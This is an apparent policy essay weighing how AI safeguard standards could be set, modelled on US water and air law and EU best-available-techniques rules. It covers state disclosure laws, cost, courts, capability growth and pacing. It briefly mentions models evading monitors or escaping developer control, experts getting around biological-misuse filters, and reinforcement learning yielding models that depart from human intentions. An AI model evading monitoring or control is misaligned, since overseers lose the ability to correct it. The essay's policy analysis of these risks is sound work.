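Even a law with a risk ceiling would need a feasibility duty below it, and how strict that duty is depends on who decides what is feasible. In water law, the head of EPA decides and has plenty of independent evidence to draw on. The United States has tens of thousands of water systems, so if one utility calls a filter impractical, EPA can look at another that already uses it. Filter manufacturers want to sell their products and will readily show the agency how well they work. Utilities have the opposite interest, so EPA can check each side's evidence against the other's.

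An AI regulator would deal with a handful of developers, who design most of their own safeguards, run them on their own systems and keep the records of what users tried to do. An outside tester can attack a public model, but can't see how many real attacks the developer's monitoring missed or what its filter costs to run. If a developer says it can't afford a stronger filter, the main source of evidence for that claim is the developer itself.

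### Developers decide and disclose

California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own safeguards. All three laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it then applies, but doesn't set any of those thresholds or require a particular safeguard. The list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical.

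California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's will follow on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In Illinois, large developers must register with the state from the start of 2027 but don't have to publish frameworks until 2028.

A developer knows better than anyone else how well its safeguards work, but it also pays for them. These laws give it a further reason to promise little. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework and up to $3 million for each later violation, but a developer that had promised less would not be fined for the same conduct. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

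Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, also from 2028. Auditors can see unredacted documents, they can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee can't depend on what they find. But the audits test whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so an auditor could approve a developer that had followed its plan to use a mediocre filter.

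New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. The office may issue any rules needed to implement the act, but the only additional duties the act mentions concern reporting and publication. It could probably demand more evidence about a filter, but it would have a weak legal basis for ordering a developer to install one. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require minimum standards for the frameworks.

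Companies influenced which safeguards became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by the think tank CSIS, concludes that the strictest state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice passed. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation that, according to the NYU center, industry heavily influenced. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite fierce lobbying by the technology industry, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join that lobbying.

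### The argument for disclosure first

Companies will accept disclosure laws, but a better argument for them is that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up with. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for this reason. A regulator that acts too early may lock in the wrong practice. In 2023, developers relied heavily on training models to refuse dangerous requests, and a law passed that year could easily have made refusal training the required safeguard. Developers have since added separate misuse filters. Under such a law, they might have spent the money on more refusal training instead, and inspectors who had learned to check that training would have had little reason to want a change.

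The specimen law is especially vulnerable to this mistake because its regulator is not allowed to reduce protection. The regulator could drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless, but someone would probably sue, and the regulator would then have to show that the safeguard did no good at all. If the safeguard did a little good but was very expensive, the regulator would have to keep it until it found a replacement that worked at least as well.

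Disclosure can also provide evidence for a later standard. New York's legislature found that some developers weren't providing consistent or sufficient information. Under the New York and Illinois laws, developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each state will publish a yearly report, which may include recommended changes to its law, starting in 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

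This is a good argument for waiting when nobody has a working safeguard, as may be true of some ways a model could escape its developer's control. It is less persuasive for filters against weapons misuse, which developers already run. The evidence developers publish may also be hard to compare. If one reports that its filter stopped 99 percent of its own test questions and another reports 90 percent on harder ones, nobody can tell which filter is better. A disclosure law would help produce a standard much faster if every developer had to take the same test. Neither the New York nor the Illinois law requires this, though New York's office might be able to use its reporting power to get results from such a test.

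### An agency decides

The federal government's closest equivalent to an EPA for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a part of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CSIS, it has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before their release, so its staff can learn things that outsiders can't. But the agreements are voluntary, and the center has no power to make a developer hand over a model or improve a safeguard.

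The center also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under two hours. In April 2026 the center got a new director, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its research.

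The center's independence is in doubt too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The critics' worry seems more serious for feasibility decisions, because an administration that wants American models on the market quickly has a motive to call an expensive safeguard infeasible. EPA also faces political pressure, but it has to publish its reasons, answer comments and defend its rule in court.

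In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. To decide what is feasible, the center would also need the power to give every developer the same test and to inspect their records and costs. A few dozen well-paid specialists with that power could get to know every frontier developer.

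The administration seems to prefer leaving more to the industry. In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. This organization would have the technical knowledge that the center lacks, but its members would be deciding how much they all have to spend. They could agree on a weak standard that none of them would dare to adopt alone. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would at least have to be independent of the industry.

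### Reading the standard off the best performers

Congress could limit the discretion of whoever decides by writing a formula into the law. When it rewrote the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, it told EPA to base minimum standards on the plants with the lowest emissions. In an industry with 30 or more existing plants, the standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best 12 percent. In a smaller industry, the benchmark is the average of the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. EPA may not consider cost when it sets these minimums, but it does when it decides whether to require more.

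The formula makes it harder for an industry to talk the regulator into a weak rule, because the regulator starts from results that real plants have achieved. It works best in a large industry. If there are 100 plants, EPA averages the best 12, and it doesn't matter how dirty the other 88 are.

Suppose five frontier developers run filters that miss 0.5, 1, 3, 10 and 20 percent of dangerous requests in the same test. Since there are only five, the "best five" includes all of them, and the minimum standard is the industry average:

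(0.5 + 1 + 3 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 6.9 percent

The three better developers already comply. The other two have to improve, but only until no more than 69 of every 1,000 dangerous requests get through. The rule for new plants would lower that limit to 5 in 1,000.

Basing the standard on the average also gives the worst developer a perverse influence over it. If that developer's miss rate rose from 20 to 40 percent, the standard would loosen to 10.9 percent, and the developer that misses 10 percent would no longer have to improve. If the worst developer left the market instead, the standard would tighten to about 3.6 percent, even though no filter had improved.

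A drafter who copied the formula would therefore have to decide what counts as "new". In air pollution law, a plant is new if its construction begins after EPA proposes the standard, and it may then run for decades. Frontier developers replace their models much more often. If every new model counted as a new plant, nearly all models in service would soon have to meet the 0.5 percent standard, which is almost 14 times stricter than the 6.9 percent standard. If each developer counted as a plant instead, the same five companies could remain subject to the 6.9 percent standard indefinitely.

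Relying on the single best developer also has problems. That developer's filter may miss very little because it refuses almost every question about biology, or because the company serves a narrow group of customers. The test would therefore have to count wrongly refused questions too, and the regulator would have to judge whether the developer's product was similar enough to the others.

The best developer would also have some control over the standard. It might welcome a rule that forced its rivals to catch up, or it might hide an improvement to avoid being held to it. A regulator could reduce this influence by averaging the best two results, which gives 0.75 percent here, and by testing the filters itself. It could also follow the second step of the air pollution law and require more than the minimum from every developer, taking cost into account. That step matters much more for AI than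 for a large industry because the formula alone can produce such a weak standard.

### How the European Union negotiates "best available techniques"

The European Union negotiates standards for roughly 50,000 large industrial plants and farms. For each industry, such as cement or glass, the European Commission convenes a working group of national officials, companies, environmental groups and its own staff. The group agrees on which processes and pollutants to cover, then uses questionnaires to collect data on individual plants' emissions, techniques, operating conditions and costs. Commission staff in Seville turn the answers into a draft, and the group's members comment on it.

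At a final meeting, the group tries to agree on which techniques are the "best available" and what range of emissions a plant can achieve with them in normal operation. A technique counts as available if an industry could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody in the country concerned has adopted it. Members can have their dissent from a conclusion recorded if they back it with evidence. A wider forum then gives its opinion, the member states vote, and the Commission publishes the conclusions as binding law.

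National or local authorities have four years to bring existing plants' permits into line. They may allow a plant to exceed the range if its location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting it disproportionate to the environmental benefit, but they must publish their reasons.

The process gives regulators much of the information that an AI agency would lack. If a company says that a technique can't work, a competitor's questionnaire may show that it does. Companies also have less reason to fight a standard they helped write. But the work usually takes years, and the Commission aims to review each industry's standards only about every eight years. Politics also still affects the result. In 2017, member states narrowly approved limits for large power plants over the objections of Poland and several others. Poland sued, and in 2021 an EU court annulled the decision because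 the Commission had used the wrong voting rules.

An AI version could start with a questionnaire to every frontier developer about how often its filter fails a common test, how often the filter blocks legitimate requests, and what it costs to run. The working group could include outside testers and biologists and meet every year.

Confidential information would be harder to handle than in the cement industry. Developers wouldn't want rivals to see how their filters work, and attackers could use the same details. The regulator could remove company names from the data, but in a group of five, most members would guess whose figures they were reading. The regulator would probably have to keep the detailed evidence to itself and show the group only summaries. That would make it harder for developers to challenge the regulator's conclusions and for outside groups to see whether it had been too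 lenient.

Because there are so few developers, the group could also settle on the safeguards they all already use. The regulator should therefore make the final decision and be required to explain publicly why it rejected any stronger safeguard a member proposed.

### What counts as a cost

Whoever decides has to interpret the phrase "taking cost into consideration". In water law, the EPA asks what a large water system can reasonably afford. The financial cost of an AI safeguard is also the easiest cost to measure, since most of the money goes to computing power, equipment and salaries.

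Whether a safeguard is feasible depends on whose budget the regulator considers. If good protection against theft costs $200 million a year regardless of company size, it would take 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion a year and 40 percent for one with $500 million, the threshold in the state laws. Water law allows small systems more time or a variance, but their water reaches only their own customers, while a model stolen from a small developer could endanger people anywhere. A standard based on what large developers can afford, with no exemption for dangerous models, suits that risk better, though it might force some small companies to build on a larger rival's model. Filters are less of a problem for small companies because they have fewer users and so fewer requests to check.

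The cost of delay is harder to estimate. A developer might say that another month of testing would cost it $500 million in sales. If some of those customers would buy from a rival that launched first, the industry would lose less than the company. If all developers had to do the same testing, none would fall behind the others, although a foreign competitor not covered by the law could still benefit. The regulator should therefore estimate the cost of delay for the whole industry and for customers, and treat a single company's forecast with caution.

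Refused requests mainly burden users. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions a day, 100 of them dangerous. One filter misses 10 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 0.1 percent of the others. A stricter filter misses 1 percent and wrongly refuses 1 percent. Switching to the stricter filter would stop nine more dangerous questions a day and block about 9,000 more legitimate ones.

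If "cost" means only the developer's expense, the stricter filter is almost certainly feasible, because a refusal costs the company very little. If it also includes the time scientists lose, the regulator has to decide whether stopping one dangerous question is worth 1,000 wrong refusals. Leaving that time out would be simpler, but the regulator would be ignoring one of the main drawbacks of filters. Identity checks would make this decision easier, since the regulator could require the stricter filter for the public and a looser one for vetted biologists. The statute should state that wrongly refused requests count as a cost, because otherwise a court may have to decide whether they do.

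### What courts would decide

Courts have had more say over such phrases since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024. For the previous 40 years, judges had generally accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still defer considerably to an agency's findings of fact. Congress can also expressly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within that power and properly explained its decision.

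An AI regulator would therefore still have an advantage in court when defending a finding that a filter had worked in real deployment. Its advantage would be much smaller on whether "other means" includes withholding a model, or whether a safeguard is "available" when only one developer knows how to build it. The specimen law could reduce the uncertainty by defining both terms and copying the words "which the Administrator finds" from the water law.

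The Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available" for the structures that draw cooling water into power plants, without mentioning cost in that clause. EPA compared costs with benefits anyway. In 2009, the Supreme Court allowed this because the agency's reading was reasonable, without holding that it was the only possible one. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would have to choose the best reading itself. A developer could argue that "taking cost into consideration" requires an AI regulator to show that each safeguard's benefits exceed its cost. If the court agreed, a feasibility duty would become a cost-benefit test without a vote in Congress.

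Courts would have a larger role if Congress imposed a general duty of care. Senate negotiators were working on a bill with such a duty in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty of care usually leaves judges or juries to decide whether a company took reasonable precautions. They have no stake in the company's profits or the government's industrial policy, but they know less about AI than anyone else involved and depend on experts hired by the two sides. They also tend to hear a case only after someone has been hurt, so they might find a safeguard against pandemics inadequate only after it had failed.

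Even a challenge to a rule made in advance can take years. The appeals court didn't hear argument on the PFAS limits until more than two years after EPA issued them. If a court suspended an AI rule for that long, developers could release several generations of models before anyone knew which safeguards the law required.

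## Whether growing AI capability outruns a technology benchmark

Delay does less damage in water law than in AI law because a contaminant such as arsenic doesn't become more toxic during a six-year review. A new AI model may be able to help with an attack that its predecessor could not. So a filter that left a tolerable risk last year may leave far too much this year, even if it blocks the same share of dangerous requests.

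### When risk grows although everyone complies

Let the hazard be the chance that frontier models would cause a catastrophe in a given year if they had no safeguards. The actual risk is the hazard multiplied by the share of it that the safeguards miss:

risk = hazard × share missed

If the hazard grows by a factor *g* each year and the missed share changes by a factor *s*, next year's risk will be *g* × *s* times this year's. Risk falls only if *g* × *s* is less than one.

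Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and the best available safeguards miss a tenth of it, so the risk is 0.1 percent. A year later the hazard has quadrupled to 4 percent, while better safeguards have halved the missed share to 5 percent, so the risk is 0.2 percent. After another year the hazard is 16 percent, the missed share is 2.5 percent and the risk is 0.4 percent. The risk has doubled each year, although every developer has used the best available safeguards. Safeguards would have to cut the missed share by three quarters every year just to keep the risk constant.

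This is a simplification. The hazard can't quadruple for long, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. It also depends on things outside the models, such as how many people want to start a pandemic and how quickly governments could produce a vaccine. The two factors may also affect each other, since a more capable model might be better at evading its monitors but might also help its developer find holes in a filter.

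The example assumes that the law requires each better safeguard as soon as it appears. In practice the standard changes only at reviews, and a developer that does only what the law requires will keep the old safeguard until the next review. The table shows how much the risk would have grown after six years, with the same values of *g* and *s*, if developers wait for a review before adopting better safeguards.

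| How often the regulator updates the standard | Risk just before the year-six update | Risk just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Every six years | 4,096 times the original | 64 times |
| Every year | 128 times | 64 times |
| At each release, assumed to be every three months | 76 times | 64 times |

If the risk began at one in a million, it would reach about 1 in 240 before the update under the six-year schedule. Annual review avoids most of that increase, and review at each release does slightly better. But the risk ends at 64 times its original level under all three schedules, because more frequent review only removes the delay in adopting safeguards that already exist.

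If safeguards improve fast enough, the review schedule matters much more. Suppose the hazard grows by half each year while the best safeguards again halve the missed share. With annual review, the risk just after each update is a quarter lower than the year before. With six-year review, the risk would rise to 11 times its original level before dropping to less than a fifth of that original level. In that case a best-safeguards duty would work with the specimen law's annual review but not with the water law's schedule.

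### How fast capability is growing

Nobody has measured *g*. The best evidence on the speed of progress at one developer is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI in research.

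METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than those of its rivals.

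METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Outsiders can't fully check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But METR has some independence, since it took no payment for the work and was free to disclose that the redactions mattered.

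A doubled pace means that a year now brings roughly as much progress as two years used to. If the hazard rises with capability and was quadrupling each year, it would now grow sixteenfold each year. Even if safeguards also improved twice as fast, cutting the missed share each year to a quarter of its previous level instead of half, *g* × *s* would rise from 2 to 4. Speeding up both sides equally raises *g* × *s* if it is already above 1 and lowers it if it is below 1.

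Capability may grow for a while without increasing the hazard. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A model can become much better at writing software without helping anyone make a pathogen. It can also gain several abilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together, so the hazard could jump from one model to the next even if their scores are similar.

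Other measures of capability give quite different rates. *METR Time Horizons* discusses METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Under the original estimate, that length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. More recent models suggest a doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. But a model that can complete ten-hour tasks isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous as one that can complete one-hour tasks, so neither figure can be used as *g*.

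The pace could increase again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to infer how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labor matter equally, effective labor must have grown by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. After adjusting for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times.

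If each improved model speeds up work on the next, a review schedule that suits this year's pace will be too slow for next year's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, whether observed or expected. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

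### How fast safeguards are improving

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how long experts needed to find a general way around safeguards against biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives times of about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The experts succeeded with both, as they had with every system they tested.

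That is an increase of roughly fortyfold in half a year, but setting it beside METR's 1.9 doesn't show that safeguards are far ahead of capability. METR's figure compares two speeds on an index of test scores, while the institute's compares hours of expert work on two particular models. Neither measures how much the hazard grew or how much of it the safeguards missed.

The missed share doesn't fall in proportion to the effort a filter demands of attackers. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 950 of them give up within an hour. A filter that takes seven hours to beat will stop those 950, whereas one that takes ten minutes will stop hardly anyone. But if one of the remaining 50 gets through and publishes the method, the other 950 can use it. The missed share would then depend less on the filter's original strength than on how quickly the developer noticed and fixed the flaw.

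The institute's result also covers only misuse filters. It isn't evidence that monitoring would catch a model working against its own developer. And safeguards that worked well for last year's models may not be strong enough for the next ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

It is therefore impossible to say whether *g* × *s* is currently above or below one. But the evidence shows that safeguards can improve quickly when developers work on them, and a law could encourage or discourage that work.

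### Whether best-technology rules discourage invention

The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985) that best-technology rules discourage innovation. Such rules can make every plant install a known device, but they give a company little reason to look for a better one. A plant that complies gains nothing by polluting less, and if it discovers a better method, the regulator may make the whole industry bear the cost of adopting it. Regulators also tend to be stricter with new plants than with existing ones, which gives companies a reason to keep old equipment running. Ackerman and Stewart preferred tradable pollution permits, because a company that found a cheap way to pollute less could sell the permits it no longer needed.

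Howard Latin replied the same year in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, objecting mainly that critics compared technology standards as they worked in practice with alternatives as they worked in theory. Whoever designs a permit market has to know how much total pollution is safe, and someone has to measure what each plant emits. Regulators with little information and small budgets might do worse with such a system than with a crude uniform rule they could enforce.

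For AI, the practical objection is even stronger. A regulator can't issue permits for small shares of pandemic risk, because nobody can measure how much of that risk each developer creates. But Ackerman and Stewart's point about incentives still applies. A developer would have more reason to invent an expensive safeguard if the regulator let it sell or license the method to rivals that had to use it, much as a filter manufacturer profits when EPA tightens a limit.

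Congress has sometimes forced companies to develop new technology by requiring a result that no one could yet achieve. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, it ordered car manufacturers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. The manufacturers said they couldn't do it in time. After the 1973 court decision on car emissions, EPA gave them another year but set an interim standard. Further extensions delayed the full standards until the early 1980s, but most American cars of the 1975 model year already had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases.

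OSHA did something similar with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, after workers developed a rare liver cancer. In 1974 it cut the legal limit from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry said the new limit was impossible to meet. A federal appeals court upheld it anyway, and manufacturers soon found ways to contain and recover the gas.

California was less successful with electric cars. In 1990 it required 2 percent of the cars that large manufacturers offered for sale in the state in 1998 to be emission-free, but it dropped that requirement in 1996 because batteries had not improved enough. A regulator that requires technology that doesn't exist yet has to decide what to do if nobody develops it.

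The specimen AI law couldn't force invention in this way because it counts a safeguard as available only after it has worked in real deployment. The catalytic converter would not have qualified in 1970. Congress could add a second duty with a deadline, such as a 90 percent cut within two years in the share of dangerous requests that get past safeguards on a common test. If nobody met the deadline, the regulator would have to extend it, as EPA did, or keep new models off the market.

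Engineers reducing car pollution also had slower growth to offset. Americans now drive about three times as many miles a year as they did in 1970, but that increase took half a century, whereas the hazard in the example quadruples every year. If each mile now produced 90 percent less pollution than in 1970, total pollution would still have fallen by about 70 percent.

### Clauses about what rivals do

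Developers have some incentive to improve safeguards voluntarily, but their own policies let them do less if their rivals do less. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

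Anthropic addresses competitors in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Time* magazine reported that in the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay would not apply if another company were level with Anthropic, however great the risk.

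There is a respectable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a careful developer that holds back an equally dangerous one may lose its customers without making the world much safer. But every company can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each wait to see whether another will release a model with weak safeguards. Once one does, the other four can each say that they are adding little to an existing danger, and if they all release similar models, attackers have five to try instead of one.

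A common legal duty would remove much of this motive. If a rival illegally weakened its filter, a developer could report the rival but could not lawfully do the same. The duty would not help with a foreign competitor or with a company below the law's spending threshold. A regulator could also reintroduce the problem by treating a foreign rival's weak safeguards as a reason against requiring strong ones at home. The specimen's rule against reducing protection would prevent that only once a standard was in place.

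Even a perfectly enforced duty would equalize only safeguards, one of the two factors in the formula. Companies could no longer save money on safeguards, but they would still be free to compete on capability and would gain by releasing a stronger model first.

Voluntary restraint is possible despite this pressure. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No incident prompted the delay. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

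### Making the duty tighten with capability

Legislators could make the duty stricter as the hazard grows. For example, a regulator might sort models into three tiers and believe that each is four times as hazardous as the one below. It could let the lowest tier miss 8 percent of dangerous requests, the next 2 percent and the highest 0.5 percent, all on the same test. The stricter limit would apply as soon as a model reached a higher tier, without a new rule.

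This removes the freezing problem only if the figures are binding even when nobody can meet them. If a model reaches the middle tier when the best filter still misses 3 percent, a feasibility duty has to allow 3 percent, and the risk rises. If the law instead requires 2 percent, the developer can't release the model yet, and the duty has become a kind of risk ceiling expressed in test results.

Faster review is easier to reconcile with a feasibility duty. The regulator could update the standard whenever a developer demonstrated a significantly better safeguard in the field or a new model gained a dangerous ability, with a yearly review as a backstop. Because the industry's pace is changing, this would suit it better than any fixed interval. However, developers would be unsure what they had to install, and the regulator would need enough staff to decide each case in weeks. As the table shows,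 faster review could reduce the risk only where better safeguards already existed.

### Slowing the growth of capability

Pacing, the remaining option, lowers *g* directly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The idea attracted support but remained vague, and Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows what that means" in operation.

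Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was more specific and proposed a federal law based on five principles. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training or internally using a new frontier model. Government agencies or licensed companies would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each developer. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help improve its successors. The government could block training or deployment when a model reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

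The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. It is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a stronger one that no human understands. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh explains that the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. If that works as intended, the wait would slow *g* while helping to improve *s*.

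Waiting would probably postpone advances in AI capability only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

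Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days. During the wait, developers would keep working with their best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These estimates come from the same forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

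The formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a delay would help. If safeguards halve the missed share each year, an extra 126 days before a given model arrives would reduce that share by about 21 percent, an extra year by half, and two extra years by three quarters. Amodei has argued that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the waiting period alone would not add that much time.

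Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Domestically, Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research to Amodei's capability thresholds. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge whether safety has kept up, though more efficient algorithms would gradually weaken the cap.

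On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In terms of the formula, the hazard could not rise again until the missed share had fallen enough to compensate. A technology benchmark does the reverse, letting capability rise at any speed while safeguards follow as far as available technology allows.

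Such limits require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words or word fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki presenting it as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, although this lets competitors see where the company stands.

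Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return but doubted that perplexity alone could serve as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives his examples in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

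Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen benchmark could therefore increase the danger even if measured capability grew more slowly.

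He would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the hazard a limit is meant to control, but they depend on tests that can become too easy for capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure, so a regulator might have the most trouble applying such a limit to the strongest models.

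## Whether AI harm can be measured without concentrations or dose-response data

A regulator that struggles to measure what a model can do will find it even harder to measure the harm the model might cause. In water law, EPA relies on measurement throughout. It sets health goals above zero using dose-response data, which show how the chance or severity of harm changes with exposure. It bases limits partly on what laboratories can reliably detect, and it uses water samples to prove that a supplier broke the law.

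### From a safe dose to a health goal

For a chemical with a safe dose, EPA starts from the reference dose, the amount a person can take in every day for a lifetime without expected harm. It then converts that amount into a concentration in water:

health goal = (reference dose × body weight ÷ daily water intake) × share of exposure that comes from water

The last term leaves room for the same chemical in food and air.

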